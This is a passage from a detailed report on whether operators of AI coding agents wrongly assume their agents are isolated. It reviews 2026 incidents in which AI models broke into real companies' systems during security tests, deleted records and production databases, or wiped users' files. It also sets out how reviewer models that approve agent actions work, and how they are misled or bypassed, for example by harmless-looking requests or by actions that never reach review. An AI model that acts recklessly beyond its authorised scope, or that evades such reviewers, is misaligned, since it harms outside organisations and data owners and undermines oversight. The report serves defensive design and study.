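Much of this evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that operators know roughly what the agent could do and have accepted the risk. The Texas instructor is the clearest example. In notes on a settings file that approves every shell command, the instructor writes that "the compensating controls are habits, not the config", and so evidently doesn't think a sandbox is providing the protection.

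Two of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues did not claim to be protected. One described "just cross[ing] my fingers" while the agent runs. The other, with three hours to deliver something, said they wouldn't read anything and would test the result afterwards.

Zhong and colleagues extend this account to a larger group. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of their 290 reports. They write that users who turn it on accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. If that is true for most of the 80, those operators knowingly took a risk and did not confuse approval policies with sandbox isolation.

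The researchers worked from public reports and didn't interview the users. Their categories for the user's part in an incident are automatic approval and uninformative prompts, with none for a false belief about isolation. An operator who turned off approvals because they thought a sandbox was running would have been put in the same category as one who didn't care. The 80 reports therefore show that permissive approval often contributes to incidents, but not why operators allowed it.

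Wu and colleagues found that people who had heard about incidents approved more, which fits the idea that operators knowingly accept the risk fairly well. The tendency of experienced Claude Code users to approve automatically and interrupt more often fits it too.

But operators can accept a risk only if they have some idea of what it is. The instructor's habits protect well against lost files but would do little for a production database that the laptop could reach. An operator can knowingly risk a day's work without ever having considered the risk to the company's cloud account. If the data belongs to customers, they may also bear the loss instead of the operator.

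Many operators who use permissive settings, particularly experienced ones, probably do so because they accept the risk. This seems less likely for operators who say they relax their settings because the environment is isolated. The surveys did not cover whether those environments were in fact isolated.

### How to tell an error from an accepted risk

Settings files don't record beliefs, so telling the two cases apart takes other evidence. The approach that Yan took to incidents is a good starting point. For each one, Yan recorded the boundary the person relied on separately from the boundary the software enforced. A study of operators could do the same before anything goes wrong:

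1. Ask the operator what the agent could change right now if it tried, naming specific systems such as the production database, and what would stop it.
2. Check the answer from inside the agent's own session, with a harmless test such as a connection that changes nothing.
3. If the operator was wrong, tell them, and ask whether they would have chosen the same settings had they known.

The answers would sort operators with permissive approvals roughly as follows:

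| What the operator says | Can the agent reach production? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "The sandbox would stop it" | Yes | The mistake |
| "The sandbox would stop it" | No | Justified reliance |
| "It could, and I accept that" | Yes | Accepted risk |
| "I've never thought about it" | Yes | An unexamined risk, without reliance on isolation |

Operators who have never thought about sandbox isolation are easy to overlook. They hold no false belief about the sandbox, so a clearer label might not help them. The question about changing the settings helps identify operators who are wrong about isolation but indifferent to it. If an operator learns that production is exposed and changes nothing, a belief in isolation probably wasn't their reason for accepting the settings.

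An operator may not have considered the production database until a question names it. Asking for a general description of the setup first would reduce this problem.

Accounts given after an accident are less reliable. "I thought it was sandboxed" sounds better to an employer than "I took a chance", and people may misremember what they believed. Records from before the accident are more convincing. If a settings file has `sandbox.enabled` set to true on a machine where the sandbox can't start, the operator, or whoever wrote the file, presumably expected a sandbox. A message telling a colleague that the agent is safe to leave alone because it is in a container would be stronger evidence, since it gives the belief as the reason for relaxing supervision. A comment like the Texas instructor's is evidence against such a belief.

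## What has happened when work assumed to be isolated was not?

The clearest cases of mistaken isolation in 2026 come from AI companies' own security tests. Developers also lost production data and personal files to coding agents that year. None of the five cases below is known to meet all three conditions of the mistake: permissive approvals, reliance on isolation, and credentials or production systems within the agent's reach. Public accounts usually detail the damage but leave out the approval setting or what the operator believed.

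### Anthropic's offline tests were online

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that models doing these exercises had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January.

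The exercises were supposed to be offline, and according to the prompts the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, knew this until late July. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human turns along the way.

The damage differed by model:

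- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, and it deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. It then entered a security company's infrastructure.
- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
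- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic relied on isolation to make the tests safe. To measure what the underlying models can do, it ran them without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released models, a practice it describes as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It wrote that after the incidents, but the earlier test prompts stated that there was no internet access, which is evidence that Anthropic was already relying on isolation.

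These test runs involved no human turns, so there was no approval step for anyone to loosen. The incidents therefore show that experts can be wrong about isolation, but not how a developer comes to choose a permissive approval setting. The isolation did protect Anthropic's own sensitive systems and customer data, which the test machines had no access to, but other organisations were harmed.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had false information about their surroundings. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have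 happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The false statement in the prompts may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. An operator who tells a coding agent, without checking, that it is in a sandbox could mislead it in the same way.

### Similar disclosures from other companies

Meta had a similar problem with the same contractor, Irregular. A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let one of Meta's models onto the internet, according to a CNN report quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The model then hacked another company. Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September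 2026).

Two other incidents from that summer had different causes. OpenAI's test environment was isolated, but an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI had overestimated how strong its isolation was, whereas Anthropic and Meta were relying on isolation that was missing. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, but the model had been given internet access intentionally, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

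### PocketOS and the token for web domains

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

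The agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. A single request then deleted the production volume and the backups kept with it in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that the company would never have stored it if they had known it could also delete production volumes.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments. But Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, while conceding that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

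The deletion left the rental businesses without recent bookings on a Saturday morning, as customers were arriving to collect vehicles. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. The permanent loss was much smaller than it looked when Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion.

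Crane doesn't report Cursor's approval setting or whether a sandbox was running. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, a bug report from the same month, a Cursor user lists three options, and each would imply a different explanation:

- **Ask every time:** somebody approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the command.
- **Use the sandbox, then the allow list:** an allow rule may have let the command run outside the sandbox.
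- **Run everything:** the command needed no approval.

It is also unclear whether Crane was relying on isolation. He counted on the token's narrow purpose, safety rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands, none of which is a sandbox. The separation between staging and production comes closest, and Crane does complain that Railway's interface didn't enforce it, but he doesn't write that he gave the agent more freedom because of it. He clearly describes misjudging what a credential could do, an error he could have made even if he understood sandboxes perfectly.

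Crane relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. After its own incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it shouldn't have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

### A live database used as scratch space

In July, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. The agent wiped the database within about ten minutes. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and Antipov (2026) reported it for the Russian security site SecurityLab in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

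The cause was much like the one in the migration example. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure, to compare two versions of the site's database design. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for this comparison, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address instead, and Prisma began rebuilding that database from an outdated set of migration files.

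All 22 tables were affected. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migration files didn't include them. The developer restored most of the data from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild the site.

The approval setting was permissive, and the agent could reach production. Antipov also writes that the agent had no isolation, no restricted database role and no manual confirmation step. The developer's beliefs about isolation are not reported. Anyone who connects an agent directly to a live database presumably knows that it can reach the data, so the developer seems more likely to have accepted the risk or not examined it than to have believed the agent was sandboxed. But the developer may have expected the tool to protect the data in some other way.

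### Full Access on Windows

In March 2026, a user of the Codex app for Windows reported on OpenAI's community forum that they had lost more than 370 GB of files (*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*). The user had added a project folder to the app, "expecting that the agent would operate strictly within that directory", and had turned on Full Access so that the agent could work freely inside it. The agent deleted most of the user's personal folders, along with installed programs and other projects.

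This case most closely matches the mistaken belief, because Full Access removes the limit the user was counting on. In July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), described similar deletions by a newer model, GPT-5.6. He said they happened most often when Full Access was on and there was no sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to redefine the home folder's location to create a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake. His account doesn't establish what went wrong in March, but it confirms that Codex can run in this mode without a sandbox.

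A second user in the thread, in Australia, also had Full Access on and lost months of professional work, including trading software. Full Access had probably turned the sandbox off, but the user quoted OpenAI's marketing of a "native agent sandbox" and concluded that the sandbox had failed.

Both users wrote after their losses, the first to ask for compensation and the second after submitting a legal claim, so both had a reason to blame the product instead of the setting. The first account is still fairly convincing because the user volunteers that Full Access was on. The user describes it as permission to work inside the project, apparently without realising that it also covered the rest of the computer.

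Other users in the thread had different beliefs. One turned on Full Access because the agent couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts, and later lost about 240 GB. This user knew about the sandbox and chose to work outside it, but the setting alone wouldn't distinguish them from the first user. Another had just had a second drive wiped and decided to "accept the risk for now" until they could afford better backups. They don't say which setting was on.

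One poster in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had used an ordinary drafts folder "as a sandbox". Codex went up to the parent folder and deleted other folders in it. The poster may have meant only that the drafts folder's contents were disposable, but a folder alone can't stop an agent from acting outside it.

Permissive settings don't explain every loss. A September report in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a Mac user's Documents folder being emptied even though the sandbox was limited to a Codex folder and approval prompts were on. The session log contained no command that would have done this, and the Trash had changed before the agent ran its first command. The poster suspects the app's setup process, not the agent.

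None of these users reported that the agent could access a production credential. Full Access probably exposed some credentials, but the reported damage was to the users' own computers.

### A virtual machine with the host's drives attached

Also in July, Claude Code deleted part of the digital archive of the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. The available account, *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* by the security blog The CyberSec Guru, is secondhand, and its dramatic tone is a reason for some caution.

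According to the blog, the agent was clearing a cache in WSL2, a Linux environment that Windows runs in a virtual machine. A quoting error made its command delete everything it could reach, including live databases inside the virtual machine. WSL2 also had the computer's C: and D: drives mounted, so the command deleted files there too. The society lost about 15% of its archival records, including the only photographs of some heritage sites.

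The blog calls this a sandbox escape, but the drives were already available inside the virtual machine, so the command didn't have to escape from anything. The blog also gives no sign that the operator had chosen WSL2 for isolation. An account written afterwards can make it look as if an operator wrongly assumed the work was isolated, when nobody has established what the operator believed.

The approval setting is not reported either. The blog says the agent was operating autonomously and that a safety classifier twice blocked the agent's attempts to stop the deletion. That would fit `auto` mode, in which a second model reviews actions, but it doesn't prove the operator was using it.

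### No case is known to meet all three conditions

| Case | Permissive approvals | Reliance on isolation | Credentials or production in reach | Conditions established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests | No approval setting to loosen | Yes | Yes, other organisations' systems | Two |
| PocketOS | Not reported | Unclear | Yes | One |
| Personal website | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Two |
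| Codex on Windows, first user | Yes | Yes, according to the user afterwards | Not reported | Two |
| Mythic Society | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | One |

The Anthropic tests come closest to meeting all three conditions. The models could take consequential actions without asking anybody, so the tests also meet the first condition if it is read literally. It is scored as unmet because no operator had chosen a permissive approval setting.

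The first Codex user would meet all three conditions if the computer held a working credential for another system, which is quite likely for a developer. The owner of the personal website would meet them only if they had believed the live database was isolated from the agent. For PocketOS and the Mythic Society, two of the three conditions are unconfirmed.

### Why these incidents can't give a rate

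Public incidents can't be used to calculate how often operators wrongly believe an agent is isolated, because they provide neither a count of these mistakes nor a count of the operators or sessions in which they could have happened. Most of the time, the agent probably does nothing harmful, so there is no incident to report and the operator may never find out about the mistake.

Even harmful incidents can go unnoticed. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic found these cases only because it kept transcripts and searched them after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and the first search missed the January case.

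The rate of break-ins in Anthropic's searches depends heavily on what is counted in the denominator. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about one run in 23,500. The second covered roughly 481 million transcripts, many from other kinds of work, and found four incidents of that severity, or about one per 120 million transcripts. Neither rate measures how often isolation was wrongly assumed, because the connection may also have been open in runs where the model did nothing harmful. To measure that, Anthropic would need to report how many runs had internet access that the company believed was off.

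There is no comparable count of total coding-agent use from which to calculate an incident rate, and the published cases are a skewed sample. People are more likely to write about a destroyed database than a deleted test file, and those who have lost files are much more likely than others to find a forum thread about lost files.

Incident databases can't easily fill the gap, because their summaries may not distinguish between kinds of error. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted a website's production infrastructure and backups during a server migration, and attributes the loss to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards". That description could fit an operator who trusted a sandbox that wasn't running, one who trusted the model, or one who knew the risk and was in a hurry.

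## Does a reviewing model in place of the human reduce the mistake?

A reviewer agent is a second model that approves or denies requests in the operator's place. It makes permissive settings less dangerous, but it doesn't correct a false belief about isolation or take credentials out of the coding agent's reach. Codex's version, Auto-review, works only with a sandbox on, so an operator who switches to it from full access also gets a sandbox. Claude Code's version, auto mode, works with or without one.

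### How Codex reviews an escalation

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the process:

1. The agent works inside a `read-only` or `workspace-write` sandbox. If the sandbox allows an action, Codex runs it without review.
2. If the agent needs to go further, it requests an escalation. Blocked network connections, edits outside the writable folders and some connector calls also lead to a request.
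3. Codex sends the request to the reviewer agent instead of the operator. The reviewer sees a compact transcript, including the operator's messages and the output of earlier commands, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning.
4. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it denies the request, Codex gives the main agent the reason and tells it to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the operator.

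Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The operator can approve only one retry of the exact action that was denied, and the reviewer can still deny the retry.

OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It doesn't add writable folders, turn on the network or weaken protected paths. The operator selects it with `approvals_reviewer`, a setting separate from the sandbox mode and the approval policy. If the approval policy is `never`, Codex makes no approval requests, so there is nothing for the reviewer to review.

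An operator could still read too much into that description. The sandbox's limits stay the same, but an approved command can run outside them without any person seeing it.

### What happened to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex ran 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

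The proportions depend on how the operator has set up the sandbox. The snapshot also doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were wrong, or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did harm. For error rates, OpenAI ran separate tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real escalations from internal use | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions, such as irreversible operations the user hadn't asked for | 90.3% denied |
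| Synthetic prompt injections that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections of all kinds, including deletions and data tampering | 90.2% denied |

The first result measures convenience. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with those of users who had approved the same kind of request, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%.

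The difference between the two prompt-injection results matters for production data because the lower result includes destructive deletions. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly let these cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that its researchers often agreed. That may be so, but how serious a deletion is depends on what is in the database, and the reviewer may not have that information.

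OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

### Claude Code's reviewer doesn't need a sandbox

In auto mode, Claude Code approves edits in the working folder and most file reads without review. It sends most other actions, including shell commands, to a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier. When Claude Code's sandbox is off, the classifier reviews many commands that Codex would run inside its own sandbox without review.

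The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only ones. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls because they may contain a prompt injection. But the classifier then can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

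Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier in March 2026. A fast first stage flagged suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsidered them. Together they blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few real actions, the true miss rate for that group could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

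In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments. By September, Anthropic's documentation listed the isolation it needs as "None". An operator who remembers the launch advice might wrongly assume that auto mode now provides the isolation itself, although the documentation does state that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

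If the operator also turns on the sandbox, the classifier can decide which hosts a sandboxed command may contact. The agent lists the hosts it needs, and if the classifier approves, Claude Code allows access to them for that one command. The operating system still enforces the sandbox, but a model has chosen part of its boundary.

### Do people catch more than the model?

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that people approve almost every permission prompt. In March 2026 it reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of them, and by August the figure was 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic infers from this that people examine some requests more closely than others, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

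For a more direct comparison, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

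This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands when they have to approve dozens of them. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so mistakes wouldn't have harmed anything of theirs. An operator might read a command more carefully if it mentioned the company's production database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

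Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. It examined sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, and looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These rates cover only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own modes, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

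Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare how well the two products resist prompt injection. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. In Codex's Full Access mode, the rate was 19.03%.

These figures don't isolate the reviewers' effect. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even in `bypassPermissions` mode (an average of 0.09% succeeded), so the classifier had little left to stop. In Codex, switching from Full Access to Auto-review adds a sandbox as well as a reviewer. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

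### An independent test with vague requests

The reviewers did much worse when *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on requests that left something unsaid. The test had 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

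| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% |

To get the Codex figures, Yang and colleagues made Codex ask for approval of commands that change something, even when they ran inside the sandbox. Those commands wouldn't normally go to its reviewer. The rates also vary between runs. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

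These results partly reflect missing information rather than bad judgement by the reviewers. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. The last column covers only those 132 actions, after the researchers added the missing rules to the requests. Without the rules, a stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help.

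The benchmark's requests are deliberately vague, so its rates probably overstate how often reviewers err in ordinary use. But real requests are often vague too, and an operator may know the missing rule without having written it down. For example, somebody asked to approve the deletion of a colleague's files might well recognise the colleague's name. Yang and colleagues didn't test people, so it isn't clear how often that would happen.

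Anthropic's 89% and this 54% miss rate are compatible because Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, whereas Yang and colleagues mostly tested ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. Commands that destroy a production database often look like the second kind. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted a storage volume, which is normal in a test environment.

### Fewer reasons to choose full access

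Supporters of reviewer agents argue that constant prompts make people less safe. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frustrated users switch to Full Access, write overly broad allow rules or approve commands they don't understand. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto gave a similar reason for adopting auto mode, saying that prompts had been pushing its engineers toward skipping permission checks entirely.

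If that is right, Auto-review could prevent the simpler form of the mistake, in which the operator believes a sandbox is running when none is. A Codex user who switches from Full Access to Auto-review gets a working sandbox, whether or not they understood that Full Access had removed it. By late April, most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app came from Auto-review sessions. OpenAI doesn't report how many of those sessions would otherwise have run in Full Access, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

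Claude Code users don't get the same benefit. If they switch from `bypassPermissions` to auto mode, a classifier reviews commands that previously ran unchecked, but the switch doesn't turn on the sandbox. If they had been running `bypassPermissions` in a container and stop using the container because they think auto mode makes it unnecessary, they lose isolation.

In August, Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He gave the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to use a particular package to download model files before running the tests. The command looks like routine setup, but if the package is malicious, it can send out any data it finds.

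When auto mode launched, Willison (2026) argued in *Auto mode for Claude Code* for a sandbox by default, because a sandbox enforces the same limits every time and a model's judgement can vary. An operator can use both a sandbox and a reviewing model, so this disagreement is more about defaults than about reviewers. Internally, OpenAI (2026) requires a sandbox, restricts network destinations and uses Auto-review for requests to go beyond those limits.

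Operators can also mistake a reviewing model for isolation because of its name. "Auto mode" could easily sound like a complete safety setting, particularly to someone who remembers that the "Auto" preset in Codex includes a sandbox. OpenAI's documentation also lists Auto-review under sandboxing, although the feature answers approval requests.

There is little direct evidence that the names mislead people about isolation. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user noticed the reviewer in their usage statistics and asked what triggered it and whether they could disable it. The thread shows that someone can use a reviewer without knowing what it does, but not that this user thought it was a sandbox. The tests of reviewers didn't measure what operators believed.

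### When production is already inside the boundary

Auto-review can stop a harmful action only if the action reaches the reviewer. The share of harmful actions it stops is therefore the share that require an escalation multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer denies. In OpenAI's test of overeager actions, the reviewer denied 90.3%. At that rate, it would stop about 90% of harmful actions if all of them required an escalation, but only about 45% if half did. A better model can raise the denial rate, but the share that require an escalation depends on the sandbox, the credentials and the allow rules.

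In the migration example with the network off, the script can't connect to production, so the agent asks to run it outside the sandbox. The reviewer then has a reasonable chance of stopping the script, because the production address may be in the transcript if the agent has printed the settings file. The reviewer can also look at files itself, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

Suppose the operator has turned on network access so that the project can download packages, without restricting the destinations. The script reads the password, connects to the production database and deletes the column, all inside the sandbox. Codex makes no approval request, so the command never reaches the reviewer. In OpenAI's illustration, this would be one of the 9,280 actions that ran without review.

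Auto-review is partly meant to block searches for passwords and tokens. But by default, the agent can usually read the operator's cloud login without asking to leave the Codex sandbox, and it can use that login if the network is open.

An allow rule can also let a command bypass the reviewer. If the operator has allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, the migration script needs no approval. OpenAI warns that such rules "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard". Claude Code handles this better because it suspends the broadest allow rules in auto mode.

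Claude Code's classifier is more likely to review the migration command, at least with the sandbox off, because it reviews shell commands wherever they run. By default, it blocks production migrations if it recognises them. Anthropic designed it to examine scripts that the agent has written during the session, but this script already existed, and the classifier normally doesn't receive the contents of files that the agent reads. It may therefore have to judge the command from little more than `python migrate.py` and the user's request to fix a test. With the sandbox on, Claude Code approves most sandboxed commands automatically, so the classifier may not review the command at all.

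*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this limits reviewers. The paper uses 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file, each paired with a safe version that uses the same command. Across six existing systems, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm ranged from 35.3% to 94.1%. The test of auto mode, one of the six, used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result isn't the error rate of Anthropic's product.

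The paper's system first runs each command in a disposable copy of the environment and shows the reviewer the effects. This reduced the harm to 7.8% while blocking only 1.0% of the safe versions. But it depends on the network being off, because restoring the copy can't undo a change to an outside database. Even with a reviewer that can see a command's effects, the agent still needs a boundary that stops its commands from reaching production.

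Anthropic recommends that operators review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An operator who wrongly believes that the agent can't reach production has no reason to think this advice applies.

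## Which settings and designs prevent the mistake?

The mistake happens only when the approval setting is permissive, the operator relies on isolation, and the agent can reach credentials or production. Removing any one of these conditions prevents it. Taking away production access is the most dependable remedy because it works whatever the operator believes.

Most of the remedies come from vendors' documentation or engineers' advice. Operators can check on their own machines whether a setting blocks what it should, but nobody has measured whether any of these remedies makes the mistake less common.

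### Refuse to run without a sandbox

Claude Code carries on without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start, so an operator who depends on one has to change that. These lines in `~/.claude/settings.json` turn the sandbox on for every project, make Claude Code exit if it can't run, and stop the agent from retrying blocked commands outside it:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
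    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

An administrator can put the same keys in managed settings, which override a developer's own. But Anthropic provides no way to lock the list of excluded commands in a developer's user settings, so a developer's `terraform` commands can still run outside the sandbox even when the company requires it. On native Windows, where the sandbox isn't available, these keys make Claude Code exit at startup.

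Codex is stricter by default. According to OpenAI, on a Mac it refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the selected permission profile, and on Linux and Windows it rejects profiles it can't support. The larger risk with Codex is that somebody chooses full access. Administrators can prevent this in `requirements.toml`, a file of limits that users can't override. An example in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* fixes both controls:

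```toml
allowed_approval_policies = ["on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
```

The first line rules out `never`, and the second rules out `danger-full-access`. The example also requires a prompt for commands that start with `bash`, `sh` or `zsh`, since a shell can run anything. Companies that use permission profiles can set `allowed_permission_profiles` instead. Codex then denies every profile not on the list, including any that OpenAI adds later.

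OpenAI applies the same sandbox limit to its own staff. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others (`pastebin.com` is the published example) and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Security staff use Codex's logs to investigate odd behaviour and to see how often the network limits block something. OpenAI doesn't publish those counts or say what the limits have prevented. The rules some of its staff wrote for `python` commands show that even a mandatory sandbox can have large holes.

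Other companies should read OpenAI's published settings before copying them. One setting, `allow_local_binding = true`, lets Codex connect to services on the developer's laptop. If developers reach the production database through a local tunnel, that setting could let Codex reach it too.

Cutting off the network has the best experimental support. It almost eliminated successful attacks in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, which tested the control against planted attacks but didn't measure how often operators leave the network open by mistake.

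### Probe the boundary from inside a session

The `touch ~/sandbox-probe` test checks only whether commands can write outside the project. A fuller probe also covers the network and key files. The operator starts a session in the usual project and the usual mode, then asks the agent to run three commands:

1. `touch ~/sandbox-probe` is the write test, which should fail without creating the file.
2. `curl -I https://example.com` tries to contact a host that isn't on the allowed list. With network limits in place, the connection fails or the harness asks about it.
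3. `head -c 1 ~/.ssh/id_ed25519 | wc -c` reads one byte of an SSH key and prints only the number of bytes read. The operator should substitute a key file that exists. The result is 1 if commands can read the file and 0 if they can't.

A default sandbox on macOS or Linux normally blocks the first two, but the third still prints 1 because the sandbox lets commands read most of the disk. The operator should decline any offer to retry outside the sandbox or to allow the host.

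`bypassPermissions` mode weakens Claude Code's sandbox. A probe that passes in Manual mode can therefore fail in `bypassPermissions` unless the operator has turned off retries, as described above, and set `strictAllowlist`. An operator who plans to leave the agent running in `bypassPermissions` learns little from a probe in Manual mode.

The operator can also check that the agent ran the commands instead of predicting their results. The transcript should show each call, and they can look for the file from an ordinary terminal.

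The previous three commands do not test connectors, which run outside the shell sandbox. For a PostgreSQL database connector, the operator can ask the agent to run `SELECT current_user` through it, which returns the name of the database account without changing anything. If that account can delete production tables, perfect results from the other three commands do not mean those tables are protected.

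Joshi recommends harsher tests for people who build harnesses, who should try to rename a protected file, rename its parent folder and create links to it. Sandbox rules identify files by path, so a command might move a login file into a permitted cache folder and read it there under a new name. Joshi believes a sandbox should block all these attempts but hasn't fully confirmed this in Crewroom.

### Leave less for the agent to reach

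In the migration example, the accident can happen only because somebody left the production database's connection details in the project's settings file. If the file contains a development database's details instead, the script deletes a column that nobody needs, whatever the approval and sandbox settings are. Separate development accounts work however the harness or the model behaves, and they also protect against a developer's own typing errors.

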